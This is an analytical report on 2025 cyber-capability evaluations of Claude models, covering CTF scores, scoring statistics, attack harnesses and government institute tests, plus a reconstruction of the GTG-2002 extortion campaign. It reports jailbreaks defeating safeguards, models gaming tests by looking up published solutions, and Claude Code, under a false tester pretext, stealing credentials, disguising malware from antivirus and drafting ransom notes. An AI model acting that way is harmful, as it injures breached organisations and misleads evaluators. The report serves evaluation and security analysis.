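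The card does refer readers to Anthropic's post *Building AI for cyber defenders*, which describes the extortion case and mentions espionage by an unnamed actor. That actor's behaviour was "consistent with Chinese APT operations", and its targets included telecommunications infrastructure. The types of target Anthropic later listed for GTG-1002 do not include telecommunications companies, so the post may refer to a different operation.

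Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August and did not mention the GTG-2002 extortion case in the model's addendum. It later dated its findings on the case to June, and it published them three weeks after the release.

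## Reading the scores behind the verdicts

Given enough attempts, the Claude models on sale in mid-2025 solved most of the easier hacking puzzles Anthropic set them and few of the harder ones. On simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, they did much better when a purpose-built harness handled the technical commands than when they issued the commands themselves. The published scores support these broad findings well but are a poorer guide to how far one model was ahead of another, because Anthropic changed the puzzles, the scoring and the tools between system cards, and some of the totals conflict.

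### The test setup

For the CTFs, Anthropic put the model on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools installed. These included Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks on known flaws, and Ghidra, which turns compiled programs back into readable code. Anthropic also watched for refusals and found no sign that they had lowered the scores.

The challenges come in several types. Web challenges involve flaws in web applications, and cryptography challenges involve flaws in how software encrypts data. In binary exploitation, or "pwn", the solver attacks an insecure program on a remote server to run code there or gain extra permissions. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. In network challenges, the solver explores and breaks into several connected machines.

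### What 30 attempts mean

In May, Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts (pass@30). If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 5% chance per attempt would therefore have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of getting credit for the challenge.

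This makes a pass@30 success weak evidence that a model is reliable. A failure is more informative, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would almost always solve the challenge at least once in 30 attempts. If it never does, its success rate is probably lower than 10%. Anthropic ran the tests mainly to rule out dangerous abilities, and generous scoring is the cautious choice for that purpose.

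The formula works for a single challenge but not for an average across many. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of half the challenges in a set and no chance of solving the rest. In 30 attempts at each challenge, it will solve about 48% of the set, but applying the formula to its average success rate of 5% gives 79%.

How much a rare success helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill. Anthropic wrote that a model that solves a network challenge once in many attempts may not help a novice who needs it to do everything, but could still help an expert if it can explore and test ideas by itself.

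Repeated attempts can be cheap. On CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws in real software, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws in a single trial costing no more than $2. With 30 trials and no cost limit, it reproduced 66.7%, at about $45 per flaw attempted. Anthropic argued that many trials better represent a motivated attacker, who is rarely limited to one cheap try.

### How Anthropic graded difficulty

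Anthropic graded its challenges with SOLVE, Irregular's scale from 0 to 10. The human solving times in this table are Anthropic's estimates.

| SOLVE score | Band | Who can usually solve it | Time, February card | Time, May card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research | Under 3 hours | Under 1.5 hours |
| 4–6.9 | Medium | An experienced researcher | 3–5 hours | 1.5–4 hours |
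| 7–8.9 | Hard | An expert researcher | Well over 5 hours | Well over 4 hours |
| 9–10 | Expert | Someone with top skills | Not given | Not given |

The score boundaries stayed the same between the two cards, so only the time estimates changed. Anthropic called them very rough.

In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, an assessor separately rates how hard it is to analyse a challenge's code, find the flaw and write a working attack, and how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires. A formula then combines the four ratings into a score close to the highest of them. A short, readable program with a very subtle flaw therefore gets a high score.

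Irregular checked the scale against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, a competition with 2,073 registered teams. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in how long the first solution took, both on a logarithmic scale. The fit is good for a scale that needs no competition to produce a score, but it only shows that the scores track difficulty for people. Irregular noted that people and AI models may find different things difficult, and that experts may score the same challenge differently.

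Irregular explicitly excluded simulated network attacks from the scope of the first public version of SOLVE, but Anthropic placed its network challenges in the same bands. "Medium" is therefore less well defined for a network challenge than for a web challenge. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which extends the scale to whole operations, describes finding and exploiting flaws as "only one of the cyber capabilities needed to conduct a full operation".

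For its Cybench results in September, Anthropic used different difficulty bands with the same names, based on how long the first team to solve each challenge took in the original competition. A "hard" Cybench challenge took that team more than an hour and a half, but it may not be hard on the SOLVE scale.

### What Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 solved

Anthropic published the May results by category and, within each category, by difficulty. The totals in this table are the sums of those figures.

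| Challenges | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 12/15 | 11/15 |
| Cryptography | 8/22 | 7/22 |
| Binary exploitation | 5/9 | 3/9 |
| Reverse engineering | 4/8 | 3/8 |
| Network | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| **All five categories** | **31/58** | **25/58** |
| Easy | 23/29 | 21/29 |
| Medium | 5/15 | 2/15 |
| Hard | 3/14 | 2/14 |
| Cybench (overlaps with the categories) | 22/39 | 22/39 |

Both models solved more than 70% of the easy challenges, but Opus 4 solved only a third of the medium ones and Sonnet 4 solved two of 15. By Irregular's descriptions of the difficulty bands, the models could often do what a newcomer to security research can, but only occasionally what an experienced researcher can.

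The results for hard challenges mostly reflect performance in cryptography, which accounts for nine of the 14. Each model solved two of those nine. Of the other five, Opus 4 solved one, in reverse engineering, and Sonnet 4 solved none. Five challenges provide little evidence about difficult work outside cryptography.

The two models tied on Cybench, but Opus 4 solved six more challenges across the five categories. Anthropic included the Cybench results in the category scores, so Opus 4's lead must come mostly from the private challenges. If all 39 Cybench challenges are among the 58, Opus 4 solved nine of the 19 private ones and Sonnet 4 solved three. The exact split is uncertain because Anthropic also listed forensics and miscellaneous challenges without giving their scores, and some Cybench challenges may belong to those categories.

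This matters because the attackers may have used either model. The two look about equally capable on the public benchmark, but Opus 4 looks clearly stronger on the private challenges. The private results probably deserve more weight, since Anthropic designed those challenges to be harder than public ones and closer to real attacks. Models may also have seen solutions to public challenges in their training data.

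In the network category, the models differ by one challenge. Both solved the only easy challenge, and Opus 4 also solved one of the three medium ones.

### How Sonnet 3.7 compares

In February, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 3.7 had solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and four of 13 medium ones, counting a challenge as solved if any of five to 30 attempts succeeded. The previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had solved 11 easy and two medium challenges. Sonnet 3.7 solved seven of eight web challenges, three of four in cryptography and five of 13 in binary exploitation. It solved none of the four reverse-engineering challenges or the four network challenges. Its other two successes were on the simulated networks with the Incalmo harness.

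That makes 17 out of 36, or 47%, against 53% for Opus 4 in May. The six-point difference is a poor measure of progress because the February total includes the simulated networks and leaves out Cybench, while the May total does the reverse. The February tests also had no hard challenges. Of the 44 May challenges that weren't rated hard, Opus 4 solved 28 (64%) and Sonnet 4 solved 23 (52%). These still differ from the February challenges, because Anthropic had cut the binary exploitation set from 13 challenges to nine, and the cryptography set had grown from four to 22.

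A rule in the February card allows a better comparison. Anthropic said it would run its hardest challenges on a model that solved medium ones in network attacks, binary exploitation and at least one other category. Sonnet 3.7 solved no medium challenges in network attacks or binary exploitation. Opus 4 solved one in each, as well as medium challenges in web and cryptography, so it just met the rule. Sonnet 4 did not, but Anthropic ran hard challenges on it anyway.

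Anthropic's standard for when skill in binary exploitation could meaningfully help an attacker also became less exact. In February, Anthropic looked for a success rate near 100% on easy and medium challenges, but in May it looked only for consistent success. Opus 4 solved five of the seven easy and medium challenges in this category and Sonnet 4 solved three, so both fell well short of the February standard.

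A captured flag does not always show that the model has the skill the challenge was meant to test. In one February challenge, Sonnet 3.7 had trouble connecting to the program it was supposed to attack, so it searched the machine's files and found the flag there. Anthropic reviewed some transcripts for false successes of this kind.

### Was it 58 challenges or 48?

*From Scripts to Strategy*, Irregular's account of the Claude 4 evaluation, reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25. The system card gives the same numbers of successes, but its categories add up to 58 challenges. Opus 4's success rate is 65% with 48 challenges and 53% with 58, while Sonnet 4's is 52% with 48 and 43% with 58.

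The matching successes suggest that both companies were describing the same runs. If so, neither model solved any of the ten extra challenges. Those ten probably don't include any web challenges, because Irregular reports that Opus 4 solved 80% of the web category, which is exactly 12 out of 15. Opus 4 failed ten or more challenges only in cryptography, so the extra challenges were either all cryptography challenges or from several categories.

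A simple misprint is unlikely. The card's breakdown by difficulty also adds up to 22 for cryptography and 58 overall, so several numbers would have to be wrong. A later correction didn't cause the mismatch either, because Anthropic gave the same cyber figures in the original version of the card. Irregular may have left some challenges out of its count, but neither company explained the difference in these documents. Neither total can be ruled out, so any percentage should come with its denominator. Opus 4 leads by six challenges under both totals.

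### Opus 4's lower score in August

Opus 4's Cybench score fell between reports, from 22 of 39 challenges solved in May to 16 of 35 in August. The August result appears in Anthropic's addendum for Opus 4.1, the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which reports that the new model solved 18 of the 35. Both times, Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts.

Dropping four challenges cannot explain the fall in Opus 4's score. Even if Opus 4 had solved all four in May, it would still have had 18 successes on the remaining 35, two more than its later score. If it had solved none of the four, the gap would be six. So Anthropic must have run Opus 4 again, changed the setup, or changed how it scored the results.

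Chance could explain a loss of two solved challenges, but a loss of six would be much harder to explain that way. A challenge that a model solves 5% of the time has a 21% chance of going unsolved in a new set of 30 attempts. If Opus 4 had ten challenges at about that level, two evaluations of the same model would typically differ by one or two solved challenges.

The right explanation depends partly on why Anthropic dropped the four challenges. Anthropic wrote that it had tested Opus 4.1 on challenges that were not yet saturated, meaning models could not already solve them easily. That would suggest Opus 4 had solved the missing four. But Anthropic may have been unable to run them. According to hugobowne's *Section 3*, a summary of the system card for the later model Claude Mythos Preview, that model was also tested on only 35 Cybench challenges, because of infrastructure constraints.

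Opus 4.1's two extra successes are weak evidence that it was better at hacking than Opus 4, because Opus 4's own score changed by at least as much between cards. Scores also changed between cards in an unrelated test of making code run faster. In August, Anthropic reported a best speed-up of about 73 times for Opus 4 and 58 times for Opus 4.1. In September, it reported 49 times for Opus 4 and 67 times for Opus 4.1, which reversed their order.

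This affects the Opus 4.1 verdict more than the others, because the Cybench comparison is the only cyber score in the addendum. The comparison is consistent with the incremental improvement Anthropic describes, but almost as consistent with no improvement.

### The jump to Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic ran Cybench again for the Sonnet 4.5 release, this time with 37 challenges.

| Published in 2025 | Model | Challenges | Successes counted | Result |
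|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Sonnet 3.7 | 34 | At least one | 15 (44%) |
| May | Opus 4 | 39 | At least one in 30 attempts | 22 (56%) |
| May | Sonnet 4 | 39 | At least one in 30 attempts | 22 (56%) |
| August | Opus 4 | 35 | At least one in 30 attempts | 16 (46%) |
| August | Opus 4.1 | 35 | At least one in 30 attempts | 18 (51%) |
| October | Sonnet 3.7 | 37 | At least one in 10 attempts | 35.9% |
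| October | Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | At least one in 10 attempts | 76.5% |

The October figures are the most useful for measuring progress because Anthropic reported them for the same set of challenges and the same number of attempts. Sonnet 4.5 had more than double the success rate of Sonnet 3.7. It also did better with one attempt than Opus 4.1 did with ten. Anthropic reported that it passed 80% with 30 attempts.

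So the largest step came with a model that neither campaign used, and its scores should not be attributed to the attackers' model. Treating the 76.5% as the level of "Claude in September 2025" would overstate what GTG-1002 had available. According to hugobowne's summary, two later models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, both solve every challenge that Anthropic ran, on a single attempt.

Sonnet 4.5 also did best on Irregular's 23 private challenges. Anthropic reported gains in almost every category, mainly on medium and hard challenges, but near-zero performance on expert ones. In September it reported the average success rate per attempt, whereas in May it had counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, so the percentages from the two cards are not comparable. The September measure better shows how dependable a model is, but it is worse at ruling out a rare success on an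 expert challenge. For example, a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts scores close to zero but has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

### Simulated networks and the Incalmo harness

In the early tests on simulated networks, the models worked through Incalmo, an attack harness that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic developed. Anthropic's June 2025 post *cyber toolkits* compares Incalmo to a translator. The model decides what to do next, such as exploring part of the network or moving to another machine, and Incalmo turns that decision into the exact commands. The model can still ruin the attack by choosing the wrong target, but it is much less likely to do so by mistyping a command, so these tests measure planning more than technical execution.

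The researchers tested six language models on ten simulated networks, one of them modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Without Incalmo, according to Anthropic, no model completed an attack on any network, and the only partial success was Claude 3.5 Sonnet copying a single file from one of them. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four others. Campus Technology's *Research* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models in the study, so the benefit was not specific to Claude.

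These networks were easier to attack than real ones because nobody was defending them. The attacks also relied on known flaws, so the models did not have to discover new ones. Anthropic added that the researchers had built some of Incalmo's tools for these scenarios, and that an attacker would need to add others to threaten real networks.

Sonnet 3.7 fully succeeded on two of three ranges, with five attempts at each. On the harder of the two, it broke into web servers, found login details there for employees' machines, and then found others that opened the databases. Anthropic wrote that the model's usual mistake was to stop after extracting only part of the data.

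The May results are much less precise. Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7 on all three ranges, which could mean that it solved the third range, succeeded in more of its attempts, or extracted more data before stopping. Anthropic did not run Sonnet 4 on the ranges in May. For these two models, the only numbers published for Anthropic's two key indicators of catastrophic risk are therefore from the network challenges, where Opus 4 solved two of four and Sonnet 4 solved one.

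### The ranges without the harness

In September, Anthropic replaced Incalmo with a plain command line because the models had become more capable. It also lowered the threshold for success to obtaining one critical asset, such as a valuable file, in at least one of five attempts. Anthropic separately measured how much of the valuable data each model obtained and how many of the five attempts succeeded.

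At least one model succeeded on each of four ranges, and no model obtained anything of value on five others. On the four, Sonnet 4.5 equalled or beat earlier models on almost every measure. It obtained the largest share of critical assets and consistently outperformed Sonnet 4. This comparison provides the Sonnet 4 range results that were missing in May, but it came four months after Sonnet 4's release and did not use the harness.

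The older models did worse, with Sonnet 3.7 the weakest. Anthropic wrote that before Sonnet 4.5, no model had succeeded on Dumbbell, the type of network with 15 vulnerable web servers. The older Claude models could therefore have obtained any critical assets without Incalmo on at most three of the nine ranges.

With the Incalmo harness, Sonnet 3.7 had fully solved two of three ranges in February. The older models had more trouble in September, when they also had to write and correct every command, so those results do not show that they were unable to plan an attack on a network of this size. GTG-1002 had its own harness, so the earlier tests may be the closer comparison, but only to the extent that its harness did similar work to Incalmo.

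The five unsolved ranges are Anthropic's main numerical evidence that Sonnet 4.5 could not run an attack by itself. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts, which was five per range. If Sonnet 4.5 had a 20% chance of success on each attempt at a range, it would still fail all five about a third of the time. The failures are more convincing together, because with a 20% chance on every range it would fail all 25 attempts only 0.4% of the time. With a 5% chance, it would fail all 25 about 28% of the time. Frequent success is therefore very unlikely, but the tests cannot rule out occasional success, which could matter to an attacker with many targets.

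Anthropic later emphasised the successes. Security specialist Bruce Schneier's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* quotes an Anthropic post saying that Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks without the custom toolkit, which fits four out of nine. In the Equifax simulation, the model extracted all of the simulated personal information. botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil* (2026) reproduces another passage from the post, which says that the model immediately recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote code to exploit it without looking it up. The results in the system card and the post are compatible, but someone who read only the card would learn more about what the model could not do.

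### How the models succeeded and failed

Scores that count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts can hide large differences in reliability. In May, Opus 4 solved 12 web challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 11, but Irregular's descriptions of individual challenges show a wider gap between them.

One challenge required finding a flaw in a website, using it to obtain a file, and extracting the flag from that file. Irregular found that Opus 4 solved it in well over half of its attempts, while Sonnet 3.7 did so in fewer than 1%. Sonnet 4 usually found the flaw but rarely completed the remaining steps. Pass@30 would have counted a single lucky run by Sonnet 4 the same as Opus 4's frequent success.

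The models also looked for flaws in different ways. One website identified each user by a number between 0 and 999, which an attacker could guess. Sonnet 3.7 almost never found this flaw and tried unrelated attacks instead. Sonnet 4 went through a list of common weaknesses and sometimes reached the right one. Opus 4 found the flaw by reading the site's code, and when one approach failed, it tried another. Irregular said Opus 4 adapted better and could build on earlier discoveries over long attacks.

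Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4*, published on 15 July 2025, summarised these findings and described models as approaching human-level skill at attacks "in some scenarios". This is a stronger claim about their ability than any in the May card's cyber chapter, and it appeared almost two months after the models went on sale.

Irregular found three main weaknesses in both Claude 4 models. The models lost track of their plans when something unexpected happened, had a limited understanding of network infrastructure, and often could not put their knowledge into practice. The obstacles could be small. In one of Irregular's examples, Sonnet 4 tried to save a program in a folder that did not exist. It correctly diagnosed the problem and created the folder, but then abandoned the program and began a different attack. In another, it searched a network for a server but skipped 149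 of the 254 possible addresses because of an error in its own code.

In tests that involved examining a computer's memory, the models chose suitable tools but used them incorrectly or misread the output. A person with moderate experience could correct many of these mistakes quickly. Irregular added the related caveat that the models still had difficulty keeping to a long plan "without extensive scaffolding", meaning a harness that does much of the organising.

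Sonnet 4.5 had some of the same trouble. In some cases, Irregular saw the model identify several possible solutions, including correct ones, and try none of them because it doubted they would work or had too many options. It also struggled with expert-level challenges and those requiring several complex steps. Because the model failed most of the hard challenges, Irregular concluded that it would give only "limited help" to a moderately skilled attacker. This conclusion depends on the assumption that such an attacker mainly needs help with hard problems, and the challenges did not test how much time the model could save on easy ones.

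## Using the government institutes' tests

Two government institutes tested some Claude models before release but published little about the models the attackers may have used. Their only detailed pre-release cyber report on a Claude model from this period covers the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which is older than all of those models. Most of the public results for the 2025 models came out after both campaigns, and those results cover only some of the models the attackers may have used.

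### The joint report of November 2024

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Before the launch, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested the model and shared their initial findings with Anthropic. The institutes' public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), came out four weeks after the launch, together with a longer technical report.

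In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI describe two separate sets of cyber tests. The harnesses were similar to each other and to Anthropic's, with a command line and security tools on a Kali Linux machine. Staff first ran practice versions of the tests and fixed problems that held the model back, then ran the full sets.

UK AISI used 47 CTFs, 15 from a public competition and 32 that its own and outside specialists had written privately. It graded them by the experience a person would need to solve them. The upgraded model solved 90% of the 29 tasks at the lowest level, "technical non-expert" (someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security), at least once in ten attempts. It solved 36% of the 14 tasks at the next level, "apprentice" (one to three years of professional experience). Every model failed three tasks at the "practitioner" level (three to ten years) or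 above.

With so few tasks, small differences in score mean little. The 36% is five of the 14 apprentice tasks, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The best comparison model, the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved four.

The breakdown by skill is more informative about intrusions. In network operations, the model solved 72% of the 18 easiest tasks and none of the four harder ones. It also failed all eight tasks that involved planning or carrying out a multi-step attack at apprentice level or above. UK AISI drew no strong conclusion from these failures, because it had not designed its automated tests to cover that area thoroughly.

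UK AISI also examined how much human help the model needed, which matters here because people directed Claude in both campaigns. On three tasks that the model had failed alone, testers gave it hints or corrected and redirected it as it worked. It still failed all three. In one, it consistently found two of three flaws but did not get through the core of the task, even with hints. In another, it could not write a working attack even when testers supplied the strategy and partial code. In the third, it found every device on a small network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out. UK AISI did not measure how much time the model could save a person on tasks within its ability.

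US AISI tested the model on all 40 Cybench challenges, with ten attempts at each and up to 100 messages per attempt. The model solved 13 challenges at least once (32.5%) and succeeded in 26.5% of all attempts. The best comparison model solved 14. The first human team to solve each of the 13 challenges had taken up to 75 minutes, and no model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken longer.

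### What the institutes said their tests could not show

US AISI and UK AISI wrote that their results did not indicate whether the model was safe or suitable for release. They had tried only one basic agent design, had spent far less on each task than a human specialist would cost, and expected users to find techniques that raised performance further. They had also tested a pre-release version, and noted that an updated version might behave differently.

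The institutes' tests did not cover several relevant skills. UK AISI did not assess social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or the writing of malicious code. The institutes' topics for future tests included moving through a company's network, evading its defences, gathering information about a target, and working with an expert operator. They also expected that evidence of how attackers misuse models in practice would improve estimates of real-world impact.

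The institutes tested the model's refusals separately. US AISI and UK AISI reported that publicly known jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) defeated the built-in safeguards in most of the US tests. UK AISI could also routinely bypass the safeguards. The refusals would probably not have been much of an obstacle to an attacker using the same model.

These scores are a baseline for late 2024. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out seven months later, and applying the scores to them would mean assuming that Claude's cyber capabilities had not improved in that time.

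### What the public knew when the 2025 models came out

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that both institutes had independently assessed Opus 4 for potential catastrophic risks, including cyber risks. It gave no scores, tasks or conclusions from either institute. It did not mention institute tests of Sonnet 4, so the government tests do not directly support Anthropic's verdict on that model.

Anthropic relied on the same assessments for Opus 4.1. Outsiders could not check whether they still applied, because they had not seen the findings.

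The cyber chapter of the Sonnet 4.5 card contains no government results. Anthropic placed UK AISI's testing of that model in the alignment assessment, which covers whether the model itself behaves as intended. Anthropic did not identify the red-teamers who doubted that Sonnet 4.5 could run mostly autonomous operations, so they may not have worked for a government.

The two institutes also appear to have published no cyber findings on Sonnet 3.7 around its release. That leaves no public pre-release government assessment of the hacking ability of any model the attackers may have used.

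### Later results on hacking puzzles

The US institute, by then renamed CAISI, used Opus 4 as a comparison when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, four months after Opus 4's release. In late November, CAISI published an analysis of cheating in its own tests, based on logs it had collected for other purposes. The logs include runs of Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, but the analysis gives no success rates for them.

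Some models had internet access during the tests and looked up published solutions to Cybench challenges. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had succeeded this way three times and its o3 model once, but found no such case for Claude. Copied solutions therefore probably did not inflate Opus 4's results in these runs, although CAISI's search tool may have missed some cases. Every model also tried to guess flags, but none succeeded.

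CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit a known software flaw to cause a particular effect on a server. On some of CAISI's 15 CVE-Bench tasks, Opus 4 caused the effect without using the flaw. CAISI's example of this comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which overloaded the server with data until it stopped responding. Counting such a result as a success overstates the model's skill at exploiting the flaw, but an attacker who only wants the server offline may not care how the model did it.

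UK AISI has published more about the candidate models, although most of it appeared in 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) charts Opus 4's success on technical non-expert and apprentice tasks, averaged over ten runs of up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), but the text does not give Opus 4's score. A second chart covers practitioner and expert tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, but it starts with models from August 2025 and so omits Opus 4.

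UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies to self-contained tasks like those in UK AISI's own set, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI chose this low limit so that it could compare models over time, and wrote that it understates what the models can do. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimated times for the others.

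The 80% standard is also demanding. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, used a 50% standard and found that the best models of mid-2025 could complete cyber tasks that take an expert more than an hour. The report does not name those models, so the longer time may not apply to Claude.

According to the same report, the best models completed apprentice tasks 50% of the time on average, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. The 50% is not directly comparable with the 36% from 2024, because it is an average over all attempts, while the 2024 figure is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. The model solved five apprentice tasks in 2024, so its average success rate could have been anywhere from about 4%, if it solved each of them once, to 36%, if it solved them every time. The improvement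 in reliability may therefore have been much larger than 14 points.

UK AISI also spent two weeks improving the harness of one unnamed leading model, which raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute acknowledged that it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities, particularly when attackers use them.

### The 32-step corporate network

UK AISI knew the limits of CTFs before it tested Opus 4. In a February talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticised CTFs as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring. He described the institute's move to custom cyber ranges with realistic networks and defensive tools.

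One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. The attack has 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database, and the main stages include reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering. Testers score partial progress using nine milestones.

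Two of the Claude models discussed here appear in the results. UK AISI gave Sonnet 3.7 ten runs of up to 10 million tokens. It gave 15 runs with the same limit to Sonnet 4.5, plus five of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview later became the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, so neither Sonnet model had finished it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the second-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16, so the Sonnet models averaged no more than 16.

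Sonnet 3.7's result is the weaker evidence, because UK AISI stopped that model's runs at a tenth of the larger budget and found that models kept making progress as the budget grew. The cost of the larger budget would not have deterred a well-funded attacker. UK AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for the later Opus 4.5.

Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are not among the nine models in these results. They came out between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, so they probably would not have finished the range under the same conditions either, but it is harder to say how far they would have got.

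The range is easier and narrower than a real intrusion. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in. UK AISI also wrote that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. In 2026, the published ranges still lacked the defensive tools that Ghanem had described in early 2025.

The range results also affect the broadest claim in the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic's conclusion about all current AI models. UK AISI called Sonnet 4.5 a "sub-cyber-frontier" model, meaning that other models had stronger cyber capabilities. Anthropic had reported that Sonnet 4.5 beat the best published results on the public benchmarks it used. Both can be right because the tests and comparison models differed. But if some other companies' models were better at hacking, tests of Claude were weaker evidence for a claim about all current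 models.

### The public record by model

| Model | Pre-release government cyber findings | Later government evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Sonnet 3.5 | Published four weeks after release | Not needed for this comparison |
| Sonnet 3.7 | None known | Did not finish the 32-step range in 10 runs of up to 10 million tokens |
| Sonnet 4 | None known | No result on the 32-step range |
| Opus 4 | Both institutes tested it; findings unpublished | Charted on the two easier levels of CTF, 10 runs of up to 2.5 million tokens; CAISI's analysis of cheating |
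| Opus 4.1 | No new tests | No result on the 32-step range |
| Sonnet 4.5 | None in the card's cyber chapter | 80% success on 16-minute tasks at 2.5 million tokens; did not finish the range in 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens and five of up to 100 million |

Only the middle column is relevant to whether a release decision was reasonable at the time. The last column can help establish what the models were able to do, but those results did not exist when Anthropic made its decisions. Testers in 2026 also had better harnesses and knew more about what slows models down.

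Small changes to a model can also matter, so a pre-release test of one version can miss abilities that the released version has, even if the testers did their work well. UK AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. UK AISI reports that a newer version of the same model finished it in six of ten, and also completed a second range that no model had completed before.

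### What an unpublished test is worth

An unpublished test can still influence a developer. If the institutes told Anthropic in May 2025 that Opus 4 was better at network attacks than Anthropic's own tests suggested, the company could have strengthened its monitoring before release. Outsiders cannot tell whether anything like this happened.

Readers do not have the test result, but they can learn a little from the fact that the release went ahead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader sees a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A government test would raise an alarm for 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and an alarm would stop the release half the time. If the reader knows only that the model was tested and released, the chance of danger falls to about 7%. A published result would change the estimate more, lowering it to about 4% if there was no alarm or raising it to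 57% if there was one.

Even the small reassurance in this example depends on the assumption that an alarm would often stop a release. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that could have forced it to stop a release, and the institutes had expressly declined in 2024 to say whether a model was fit for release. "Both governments tested it" therefore describes Anthropic's procedure and should not count as a second opinion in favour of the verdict.

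Because the institutes' findings are not public, outsiders also cannot conclude from the campaign that their assessment failed. If GTG-1002 used Opus 4, the institutes may have missed an ability that the attackers later exploited, or they may have described it accurately in a report that only Anthropic and officials read.

UK AISI withholds information about its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is a good reason to keep some details private. But in 2024 the institutes published cyber success rates by difficulty, even though UK AISI withheld all of its biology findings. Publishing the same rates for Opus 4 in May 2025, with the number of tasks and attempts, would have given the public independent figures to compare with Anthropic's three months before the first of the two campaigns became public.

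## Reconstructing what Claude did in the campaigns

Almost everything the public knows about the two campaigns comes from Anthropic, which could see what the attackers sent to Claude and what Claude sent back. Anthropic could not see the work the attackers did by hand or with other tools. Its accounts are therefore stronger on which tasks Claude attempted than on how many attempts succeeded or how much of the work people did.

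### The extortion campaign

The criminal behind GTG-2002 ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, the operating system that Anthropic also used for its CTFs. According to Anthropic, the criminal wrote preferred methods and rules for ranking targets in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code consulted throughout. The criminal posed to Claude as an authorised security tester, as GTG-1002 later did.

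Claude Code first scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to log in to an organisation's network remotely, and sorted the possible entry points by country and technology. The criminal then picked victims opportunistically from the results. Anthropic wrote that Claude identified vulnerable systems at a high rate but gave no figure, and such a rate would not show how many of those systems were broken into.

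Once inside a network, Claude located the most important servers, extracted several sets of credentials, and advised on how to gain higher privileges and reach other machines. Anthropic described this as real-time support during live intrusions, so a person was probably directing the work as it happened.

It is unclear who obtained the initial access. Anthropic wrote in November that the criminal had begun the intrusions with compromised VPNs. Claude may have helped compromise them, or the criminal may already have had working logins from elsewhere, in which case Claude's part began only after someone else had finished one of the harder stages.

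Claude also wrote and disguised malicious software. It altered a publicly available tool for tunnelling traffic so that Windows' built-in antivirus would not recognise it, wrote a substitute from scratch, and disguised harmful programs as legitimate Microsoft ones. When some disguises failed, it proposed others, but Anthropic did not report how well these worked.

The victims included a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers. Claude extracted and sorted social security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled documents. Anthropic wrote that the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations, but did not say how many of them lost data.

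Claude used the stolen financial records to suggest ransom amounts and drafted the extortion notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

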